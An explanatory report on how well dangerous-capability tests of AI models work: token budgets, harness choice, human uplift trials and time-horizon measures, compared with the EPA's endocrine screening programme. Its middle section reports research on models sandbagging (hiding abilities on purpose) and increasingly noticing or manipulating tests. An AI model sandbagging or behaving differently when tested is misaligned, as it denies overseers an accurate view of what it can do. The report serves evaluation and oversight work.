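Small token budgets also affect long tasks more than short ones. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed a test that stopped at 2.5 million.

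AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models in cybersecurity, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the growth trend in horizons about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. AISI had earlier estimated, from tests with the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If the same increase applied to that estimate, the horizon would double about every three months.

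Giving a model more compute cannot reveal more capability if the test has no harder tasks left. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its cybersecurity set, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, so the set could not measure how far the models' abilities extended beyond that.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

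The clearest recent example of an elicitation gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed by the non-profit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a person.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote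 about a sixth as much.

OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra that September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, published on the same day, and the cost of each run. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

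| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

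A developer who had set an indicative threshold of 80% would have cleared Astra at every level of effort on the Standard harness and flagged it at every level on the Provider Adapter. Any threshold between 63% and 96% would have given the same contradictory results.

A tester who used only the Standard harness could easily have missed the problem. As reasoning effort increased from high to max, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% and then 62.7%, so it might have seemed to be nearing its limit. With the other harness and no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7%. The best result also cost less than the best run on the Standard harness, so weaker tests are not always cheaper.

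The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. This allows a fair comparison between models. The Provider Adapter harness keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, so it measures what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it.

The Provider Adapter is usually better for testing possible misuse, because an attacker could use the same features OpenAI offers its customers. The Standard harness is better for measuring how far Astra has advanced beyond other models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure, which many people then compared with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both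 on the Standard harness.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities, and the 80% threshold is invented. But a harness that discards a model's plans would probably lower its score on any long task, including a cyberattack.

### Hidden abilities and awareness of being tested

Better tools and larger budgets help a model that is trying to succeed. They may not help if it is sandbagging.

In 2024, researchers began training models to hide abilities, to check whether testers could recover them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the full ability. Reinforcement learning often worked too, even when testers had no examples to train on and could only score answers.

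Later work found that recovering an ability was easier than proving that a model had hidden it. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team could not reliably identify them. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a screen, since the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do.

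In both studies, the researchers created the hidden abilities themselves. A model that learned to sandbag during ordinary training might be harder to fine-tune back to full performance.

Models have also become more likely to mention that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of one experimental OpenAI training run. This rate includes only cases where the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning, so the model could have been aware of being tested more often.

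These tests measured behaviour, and a model that recognises a test of ability may still perform as well as it can. But developers can no longer assume that a model will act the same way in a test as outside it. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two responses to sandbagging. The company can use an elicitation method that overcomes it, such as fine-tuning, or base its decision on a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without sandbagging. That estimate is hard to make because nobody has seen the model's real performance.

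### Anthropic's defence of its 2024 assessments

Anthropic defended its early tests by arguing that weak elicitation did not matter, because its models were far below the thresholds.

In its report on Claude 3, Anthropic said it had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities, especially in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its evaluators still believed the model was below every warning level. In October 2024 Anthropic repeated that its models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds", even though some tests had lacked certain elicitation techniques.

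Anthropic had also stated that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that crossing them was unlikely. The critic had already accepted that better elicitation probably would not have changed the outcome, so the two agreed about the danger from those models. Their dispute was over how Anthropic had described its testing.

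The defence works only if

measured score + elicitation gap + gains before the next test < dangerous level

A developer therefore needs an upper limit on the elicitation gap. Anthropic had warned that better fine-tuning, prompts and tools could raise Claude 3's abilities "quite substantially", but this does not set an upper limit. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, though it rested on judgement.

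Even a margin based on a measured gap may be too small for the next model. In OpenAI's July test, better settings raised Sol's score by 25 points. A developer relying on that result to protect a threshold of 80% would flag any model that scored at least 55% on the Standard harness. In September, this rule would have flagged Astra at max or extra high effort but cleared it at high effort, where it scored 54.8% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the other. The comparison is rough because the July test used only the public games.

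The defence also requires slow progress between tests. Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule allowed three months for improvements made after training until October 2024, when the company extended this to six months because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time for thorough testing.

Anthropic roughly estimated that improvements made after training were worth a threefold increase in compute each year, or about 1.7-fold over six months. Since the rule also allowed almost a fourfold rise in effective compute, a model could gain the equivalent of nearly seven times the compute of the last one assessed before a full assessment was due. A single new technique could also add more than the estimated average, since most of those that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute on the tasks they suited.

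AISI's results show how much the two problems could matter together. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon in cybersecurity reaches 40 hours. A test with 2.5 million tokens gives a horizon of 2 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, models seem to be about 20 months from the threshold. With 50 million tokens, the horizon is 14 hours, and models are about seven months away. If progress is also 60% faster than measured in the small-budget tests, they will reach the threshold in less than five months, before a six-monthly assessment is due.

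Anthropic's own defence did not last long. By May 2025, it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards.

### Reducing the gap and what it costs

The simplest remedy, a safety margin, takes no work to set up but sends more models for in-depth study. The margin must also fit the test. With a threshold of 80%, a developer using the Standard harness would have needed a margin of more than 17 points to flag Astra at max effort, and more than 62 points at low effort. It is usually better to reduce the gap first and use a margin for what remains.

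One way to miss fewer capabilities is to require a minimum amount of elicitation in every test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required at least basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and seldom refused. A fuller standard would also specify the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can solve harder tasks when given more compute. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At those prices, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 and at most $60,000. Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. Evaluators can calculate the cost per success by dividing the total spent on all attempts by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises when agents spend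 the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. Knowing the cost per success helps testers avoid waste, but an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more.

The Astra results show that checking the budget is not enough if the harness is poor. A developer should compare at least two harnesses, including the one it provides to customers, and update the minimum as new tools appear. AISI also points out that computing keeps getting cheaper, so attackers may later afford budgets that seem unrealistic today.

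Fine-tuning a test version of a model can reduce refusals, teach it to use unfamiliar tools and recover some hidden abilities. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, each version would cost less than $1 million, although a developer might need several for different risks. The developer must keep the fine-tuning tasks separate from the test tasks because, as AISI warns, it may overestimate the abilities of a model that has been trained on the test tasks.

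How much fine-tuning is realistic depends on who will have access to the model. OpenAI says its tests should include fine-tuning if the company plans to release a model's weights, since anyone could then fine-tune it. Anthropic also considered customers using its fine-tuning services and thieves modifying a stolen model.

Finally, a developer can occasionally run both the cheap test and a full-effort version on the same model to measure the gap. ARC Prize's two best runs with Astra cost about $45,000 together, and all 12 cost about $359,000. Testing for dangerous abilities might cost more, especially if experts have to build the tools. The developer should include some low-scoring models, since it would otherwise clear them. Their results would also help it estimate the screen's sensitivity. AISI has found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so an old measurement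 will probably underestimate the gap.

Evaluators could spend less on full-effort runs if they could predict the results from smaller ones. AISI is working on this and in July 2025 published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, listed on its *Science of Evaluations* page. A prediction based on the wrong harness could still be far off. The early scores from Astra's weaker harness gave little sign that Astra could reach 99.9%.

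Some attackers could not match a developer's full effort to draw out a model's capabilities, so full effort is not always the right standard. A beginner may be unable to build an elaborate harness or recognise the best of 50 answers. In the virus trial, novices with leading models were no more likely to finish the core steps than novices with only the internet. A developer worried about beginners therefore needs to know what beginners can get from a model, as well as what its own engineers can.

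## Whether in-depth studies answer in time

Only a trial with people can show how much beginners gain from a model, and such trials are slow. A developer can use the result in a release decision only if the trial finishes before the decision and is precise enough to affect it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is probably the best-documented in-depth study of an AI risk. Its results for mid-2025 models were fairly imprecise, and by the time they were available, developers were releasing stronger models.

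### The design of the virus trial

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned them to the model group or the internet group. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. The model group used model versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

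Participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were, in sequence, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than ordinary laboratory work.

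### Why nine completions settled so little

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence, or about 14 and 31 people. With 75 people per group, the study would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also too high. Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group finished.

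The internet group had five completions, so the model group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had nearly doubled novices' completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. This produced the estimate of 1.4 times for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and 1.32 times for the core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

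The range for a typical task makes a tripling of success unlikely, but it is consistent with a doubling or with no benefit from the models. The pooled analysis still put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. If 6.6% of novices can finish the core sequence without a model, the upper limit of 2.35 would mean that about 15% can finish with one. The danger would depend partly on how many people try, which a laboratory trial cannot measure.

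The records of partial progress were more informative. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and got cells to grow about six days sooner. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models seem to have helped people more with starting the work than with finishing it.

### When every model fails the screen

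By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low. But passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic had supported the virus trial to get more evidence about this "zone of ambiguity", but it found the trial's results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time the results were ready.

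A high score on a dangerous-knowledge test flags a model for in-depth study. When every model scores high, the screen misses none of the dangerous ones, but it no longer distinguishes between models. All 20 of a year's leading models would qualify for in-depth study, and evaluators would need another way to choose among them.

The developer also stops seeing the low scores that Epoch AI considered reassuring and sees only high scores, which are hard to interpret.

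The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues shows the same problem in more detail. Two of its measures flagged all four domains. For the first, specialists judged whether the model's instructions reached expert level. The threshold was 10% of the sample, and the results ranged from 19% to 69%. The second measure was whether the model had given any technical instruction. Its threshold was 70%, and the result was at least 96% in every domain. Only the comparison with people who used a search engine distinguished radiological weapons from the other domains, and it required 527 participants and 67 specialists.

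That study produced results in time. Amazon tested the model before release, trained it further to address the radiological problems and updated its filters. In repeat tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Each participant needed at most two days because they wrote plans and did no laboratory work, but this meant that specialists had to estimate whether the plans would succeed.

### Study length and model turnover

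The virus trial's laboratory sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. During that time, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers gave the model group access to both, but added Claude Opus 4.1 with less than a week left. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. An eight-week trial that begins the day a model takes first place will usually end after another model has overtaken it. Automated studies can be much quicker. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks.

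| Study | Length | Length as a multiple of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon measurement | At least 1–2 weeks | 0.1–0.3 or more |
| OpenAI's further work on Astra | 25 days | 0.5 |
| Virus trial, laboratory sessions only | 8 weeks | 1.2 |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | Just over 11 weeks | 1.6 |
| Virus trial, first session to publication | 34 weeks | 4.8 |

A model can lose first place because a competitor has released a better one, which does not affect the developer's decision about its own model. But individual developers also release new models quickly. METR's update log lists GPT-5 in August 2025 and four successors by April 2026, about one every two months. METR skips some releases, so the true pace may be faster.

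Late results still have some value. Hong and colleagues' results apply to other models of similar ability and show how far question sets can overstate what novices achieve in a laboratory. A developer that has already added precautionary safeguards can also wait longer. Chemical regulators have often waited years for results, but the chemical did not change in the meantime.

### Where cyber and autonomy tests reach their limits

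Automated tests of long tasks are fast enough to keep up with releases, but they can run out of hard tasks. METR's time horizons are like AISI's, but for a 50% chance of success instead of 80%. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, which in theory takes about a day. It also needs time to set up the model, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. METR cannot cover every release, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models it had not measured.

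When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. With so few, one extra success or failure can noticeably change the estimate. METR says the tasks could still reveal a much more capable model. However, they could not accurately measure how much more capable it was.

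The choice of statistical method also matters more when few tasks remain difficult. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. If a developer had set an indicative threshold of 10 hours, a 20% correction would have moved a model measured at 12 hours below the threshold, to 9.6 hours.

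METR could add longer tasks, but it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks to measure how long they take. Having two people each attempt 50 new 64-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours in total, or about three and a half years of one person's work. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI once estimated for cybersecurity, raising the limit from 16 hours to 64 would keep the test useful for only about nine more months.

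Results from one field are also a poor guide to another. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

Harder cybersecurity tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular benchmark in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for 20, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. OpenAI's test of Astra used 20 flaws that had recently become public, which is cheaper, but newer models may learn about those flaws in training.

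### How much precision a decision needs

A trial can finish in time and still give too imprecise a result. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold gain. They also say that a developer should show that all plausible effects lie below a limit it chose beforehand, rather than treat a non-significant result as proof of safety.

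By that standard, the virus trial was more useful than one would expect from only nine completions, because even the top of its range, 2.62, is well below five. But a developer that considers a doubling unacceptable could not use the trial to clear a model, because the range extends above two.

The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on the size of the gain it must detect. Suppose 6.6% of novices finish the task without a model. By the usual approximate formula, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a trial needs about 45 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold gain, but about 440 for a twofold gain. If 30% of novices could finish an easier task without a model, about 55 per group would be enough to detect a doubling. Results on the easier task would still have to be a good predictor of results on the dangerous one.

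*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. Detecting the twofold gain would then take about 720 people per group. The stricter rate protects against announcing a benefit or danger that isn't real. For a release decision, Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities make more sense, because a trial of fixed size is more likely to miss a real danger when stronger proof of uplift is required.

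*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot with volunteers, rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how an AI system changes people's behaviour, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But a developer deciding whether to release a model does need one. Descriptions are more useful for working out what to test next, as the virus trial's records of wrong DNA sequences show.

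### Adding new models and preparing trials in advance

Researchers could keep a trial open and add new models as they appear. Medical platform trials add treatments in this way and compare several of them with a shared control group. With 77 people per group, four separate trials, each with one model group and one control group, would need 616 participants, while one trial with four model groups and a shared control group would need 385.

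The saving would be smaller in practice. Testing each new model requires new novices and a control group from the same period. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that the same people might perform differently six months later because they had become more familiar with language models. Sharing a control group also would not shorten the eight weeks of laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues instead gave new models to participants who had already started. This kept the comparison between groups fair, because everyone in the model group got access at the same time. But the result is for a changing mixture of mostly older models, so readers can conclude little from it about GPT-5 alone. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version, which gives a clearer answer about a model that may soon be out of date. A developer deciding on one release should fix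 the version. Updating the models is reasonable if the question is what novices can do with whatever is available.

Another interviewee suggested using gradual product launches as experiments by comparing customers who have a new model with those still waiting for it. This costs little and suits questions about productivity. It can't help decide whether the model is safe to release, because the comparison starts only after the release.

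A standing team could save more time by having ethics approval, tested tasks, equipment and analysis software ready before the next model arrives. On the second day of their trial, Hong and colleagues added an easier standard for a preliminary exercise because so few people had met the original one. After the sessions ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the standard for virus production. A second trial could start with these problems solved. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes could review and register sensitive protocols privately.

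About 26 of the 34 weeks from the first session to publication came after the last session. If a prepared team could report within two weeks of the last session, the whole trial would take about ten weeks. That is still longer than seven weeks, so the developer would have to delay the release or test a version from before training ended.

Studies with shorter tasks would be much faster. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes having engineers repeat about 50 software tasks with each new model. It gives a rough guess of about $10,000 per round, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. This could work for programming, but growing cells takes the same number of days whichever model a novice uses.

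A prepared protocol will itself need updating. Gupta and colleagues expect that their scoring rules, thresholds and scenarios will need recalibration as models improve.

### Carrying results over from older models

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials:

predicted uplift = b₁ × score on benchmark 1 + b₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

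The weights b₁, b₂ and so on measure how much each benchmark has mattered in past trials. A forecast could be ready as soon as the benchmark scores are. Researchers would run human trials only for occasional checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set limit.

The past trials may not be good enough to fit such a formula. Many of the public studies of harmful tasks listed by Vaccaro and colleagues have small samples or don't report their sample size. In its trials of bioweapon planning, Anthropic estimated the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.1 times in one report and 1.5 times in a later one. That gap is as large as many of the differences between models that the formula is supposed to predict.

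A screen also stops distinguishing between models once its benchmarks are saturated. If one model scores 96% and a much stronger one scores 98%, the formula will predict nearly the same uplift for both, so the screen cannot show whether an old result still applies.

A direct comparison of the old and new models would be more convincing. The virus trial's upper limit for a typical task was a 2.62-fold gain. If a developer's threshold is a fivefold gain, the new model would have to help about 1.9 times as much as the old ones to reach it. A smaller trial could check for an improvement of that size on a few tasks, without repeating the whole sequence. But the old models must still be available in their original form. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update and that the team could no longer use the earlier version.

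### Building harder screens

A harder screening test would restore some of the ability to distinguish between models that saturated tests have lost, and make forecasts and comparisons more reliable. Evaluators can base its tasks on the steps where people in earlier trials got stuck. In the virus trial, people got stuck on wrong DNA sequences and materials, and software can check many of those answers without a laboratory. If a new model makes the same mistakes, the earlier trial's result probably still holds for that part of the work. If it makes far fewer, the developer has a specific reason to run another trial.

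Such a screen would cover only some of what novices had to do. They also had to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn these skills better from a demonstration than from text, so a model's written answers may provide little evidence of whether it can teach them.

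## What the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program delivered

A screen saves work only after someone has validated it, run it and followed up on the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been trying to do this for hormone-disrupting chemicals since the 1990s, with a two-tier programme covering thousands of substances. The programme had produced screening results for 52 substances by 2015, 19 years after Congress asked for it.

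Oestrogen, androgens (male sex hormones) and thyroid hormones help control growth, reproduction and brain development. An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that mimics, blocks or otherwise interferes with hormones. Even a small disturbance during pregnancy or breastfeeding can do lasting harm, and possible effects include infertility, learning disabilities and breast cancer.

### Thirteen years to the first test order

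In August 1996 Congress told EPA to develop a screening programme for chemicals that act like oestrogen in people, and to provide for the testing of all pesticide chemicals. EPA had three years to put the programme into operation.

An advisory committee from industry, government, universities and campaign groups designed the programme. In 1998 it recommended that EPA also look for effects on androgens and thyroid hormones, protect wildlife as well as people, and include chemicals other than pesticides. According to *Failure to Launch* (2022), a critical history of the programme, the committee counted more than 80,000 chemicals in use and thought that about 25,000 were unlikely to interact with hormone receptors. EPA later settled on a list of about 10,000. It adopted the committee's two tiers to handle this many chemicals. Tier 1 would screen for chemicals that could interact with hormones,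 and only those would need the longer and more expensive studies in Tier 2.

The law also required validated tests, and EPA had none for this purpose. Scientists validate a test by showing that different laboratories get the same result and that the result is relevant to the question. In 1999 EPA promised to validate nine Tier 1 tests within two years, but it didn't finish until 2008.

In August 1999, the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and others sued EPA for missing the legal deadline. In a 2001 settlement, EPA agreed to publish a first list of chemicals by the end of 2002 and to validate nearly all the Tier 1 tests by the end of 2003. *Failure to Launch* reports that EPA missed every deadline in the agreement. NRDC had noted at the time of the settlement that a court could not enforce these deadlines, unlike those in a companion agreement on pesticides.

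EPA published the first list, of 67 chemicals, in April 2009 and began ordering tests that October. PETA (2021), the animal rights group, describes the list as 58 active pesticide ingredients and nine inert ones, which manufacturers mix with the chemical that kills the pest. EPA chose the 67 chemicals because people were likely to be exposed to them, not because it suspected them of disrupting hormones. Manufacturers had two years to submit their results. They took 15 of the chemicals off the market, which left 52.

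### What each tier measures

Tier 1 consists of 11 tests, five on cells or tissue and six on live animals. One of the cell tests measures whether a chemical changes how much sex hormone the cells produce. In two of the animal tests, technicians dose young rats and record when they reach puberty. Estimates of the cost of all 11 tests range from a few hundred thousand dollars to about $1 million per chemical. At $500,000 each, screening all 10,000 chemicals would cost $5 billion. A full set of long animal studies for every chemical would cost far more, but Tier 1 is still much slower and more expensive than a quick screen such as the Ames test.

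EPA's reviewers decide whether a chemical moves to Tier 2 through what they call a weight-of-evidence review. They consider the 11 results together with general toxicity studies and published research, and ask whether the evidence that the chemical can interact with hormones outweighs the evidence that it cannot. This lets them discount a stray result from one test, but it leaves more room for argument than a fixed threshold on a single score would.

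A positive result in Tier 1 shows only that a chemical may interact with a hormone system. Tier 2 is meant to establish whether it causes harm and at what dose. In one Tier 2 study, toxicologists follow rats through two generations and look for changes in fertility, sexual development and the survival of offspring. Others use medaka (a small fish), amphibians or quail. EPA accepts a clear negative result in Tier 2 over a positive one in Tier 1.

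### The 2015 results and what followed

EPA released its decisions on the 52 chemicals in June 2015. EPA's page *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments* divides the chemicals into three groups.

| EPA's conclusion | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| No evidence of interaction with hormones | 20 |
| Possible interaction, but existing data show no risk | 14 |
| Possible interaction, more study needed | 18 |

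The screen reduced the work. EPA needed no further hormone studies for 34 of the 52 chemicals (65%), but the screen by itself cleared only 20 (38%). The other 14 had shown signs of interaction, and EPA could clear them only because it already had better data from other sources.

For the other 18 chemicals, EPA's scientists recommended 23 studies. Thirteen were on medaka and five on amphibians. Four were comparative thyroid assays, which measure effects on the thyroid in pregnant animals and their young as well as in adults. The last was a special study of adult males exposed to one insecticide.

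Six years later, manufacturers had not delivered any of the human health studies and EPA had not ordered any of the wildlife studies, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). Five of the 18 pesticides had needed human health studies. EPA had since dropped the requirement for three and was still waiting for data on the other two. The report is inconsistent about whether EPA had formally ordered the studies of those two.

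In October 2023, EPA announced that it had enough data to make final decisions about the human hormone effects of all 52 chemicals. This did not settle the effects on wildlife, which were the subject of 18 of the 23 recommended studies.

One of the 18 did turn out to be dangerous. In August 2024 EPA issued an emergency order suspending DCPA, a weedkiller, after a comparative thyroid assay showed that it could harm unborn babies. EPA had first demanded thyroid data from the manufacturer in 2013, under its ordinary pesticide powers, and the manufacturer submitted the study in 2022. The screen had flagged a real hazard, but farm workers went on using the chemical for nine years afterward. Too few in-depth studies followed to calculate Tier 1's positive predictive value, which is how often its flags are right, and nobody has checked the 20 cleared chemicals for false negatives.

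EPA screened chemicals too slowly to keep up even with pesticides alone. It took nearly six years from the first orders to finish screening 52 chemicals, or about nine a year. Over the two decades to 2020, the number of registered pesticides rose from 890 to 1,315, or by about 20 a year, about twice as fast as EPA was screening them.

### The Inspector General's reports of 2011 and 2021

EPA's Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, first examined the programme in May 2011. By then EPA had not determined whether any chemical was an endocrine disruptor. It had no management plan, no measures of what the programme was achieving and no annual reviews. The Inspector General recommended that EPA finalise its criteria for judging Tier 1 results before the results came in, so that nobody could accuse it of bias. EPA agreed and published the criteria later that year. It published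 management plans in 2012 and 2014, but then let the planning lapse.

The second report, in July 2021, found that EPA had issued Tier 1 orders for about 4% of registered pesticides. Congress had told EPA to order tests for another 25 chemicals each year from 2011. EPA published a second list of 109 chemicals in 2013 but issued no orders for them. The programme had $7.5 million for 2021 and about four full-time staff, although budget officials said the money could pay for at least seven. Some staff said their leaders had told them to act as if the programme had no funding, although Congress had funded it.

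The Inspector General also found that EPA had begun re-evaluating the 2015 results using new criteria that neither the public nor EPA's scientific advisers had reviewed. EPA applied the new criteria only to the 17 pesticides that its scientists had recommended for wildlife studies, not to the other 35, and concluded in a draft that none of the 17 needed such a study.

Because EPA applied the new criteria only to flagged chemicals, it could remove flags but not add any, even if those criteria were better. If the old criteria had wrongly flagged five pesticides and wrongly cleared five others, reviewing only the flagged ones could correct the first five mistakes but not the other five. The results would then look more reassuring whether or not the screen had become more accurate.

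*Failure to Launch*, published the following year, stated that EPA had not found any pesticide to be an endocrine disruptor through the programme and had taken no regulatory action as a result of it. The article argues against EPA, but its account of missed deadlines matches the Inspector General's. Through its ordinary pesticide reviews, however, EPA regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of their effects on hormones between August 1999 and September 2009, while it was still validating the programme's tests.

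### Faster tests and what they leave out

The National Research Council had described the backlog of untested chemicals in a 1984 report, and EPA later asked it how toxicologists could use newer methods. The Council's 2007 report, *Toxicity Testing in the 21st Century*, proposed shifting from whole-animal studies to fast tests on human cells. Toxicologists would look for the first biological changes that lead to a tumour or a failed pregnancy, instead of waiting for the tumour or failed pregnancy itself.

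ToxCast, an EPA research programme, runs automated cell tests on large numbers of chemicals. Any one of these tests can easily give a false positive. For example, if a test uses cells that glow when a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor, a chemical that glows by itself will look like a hormone. EPA therefore built a computer model that combines the results of many tests of the same receptor. Some tests measure whether a chemical attaches to the receptor, and others measure whether the receptor then switches on genes or makes cells multiply. A chemical that acts like oestrogen should test positive at each of these steps, so a positive result in only one test is probably false.

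EPA scientists reported in 2015 that the model was 86% to 93% accurate on reference chemicals, whose effect on oestrogen was already known. This is encouraging but calls for some caution, because early trials on familiar chemicals made the Ames test look much better than it was. The oestrogen model does have a more modest aim than the Ames test, since it predicts only whether a chemical will interact with one receptor, not whether the interaction does any harm.

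EPA published results from the oestrogen model for more than 1,800 chemicals in the same month that it released its results for the 52 chemicals. It has since validated a second model, for the androgen receptor. According to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), the two models can replace four of the 11 tests in Tier 1.

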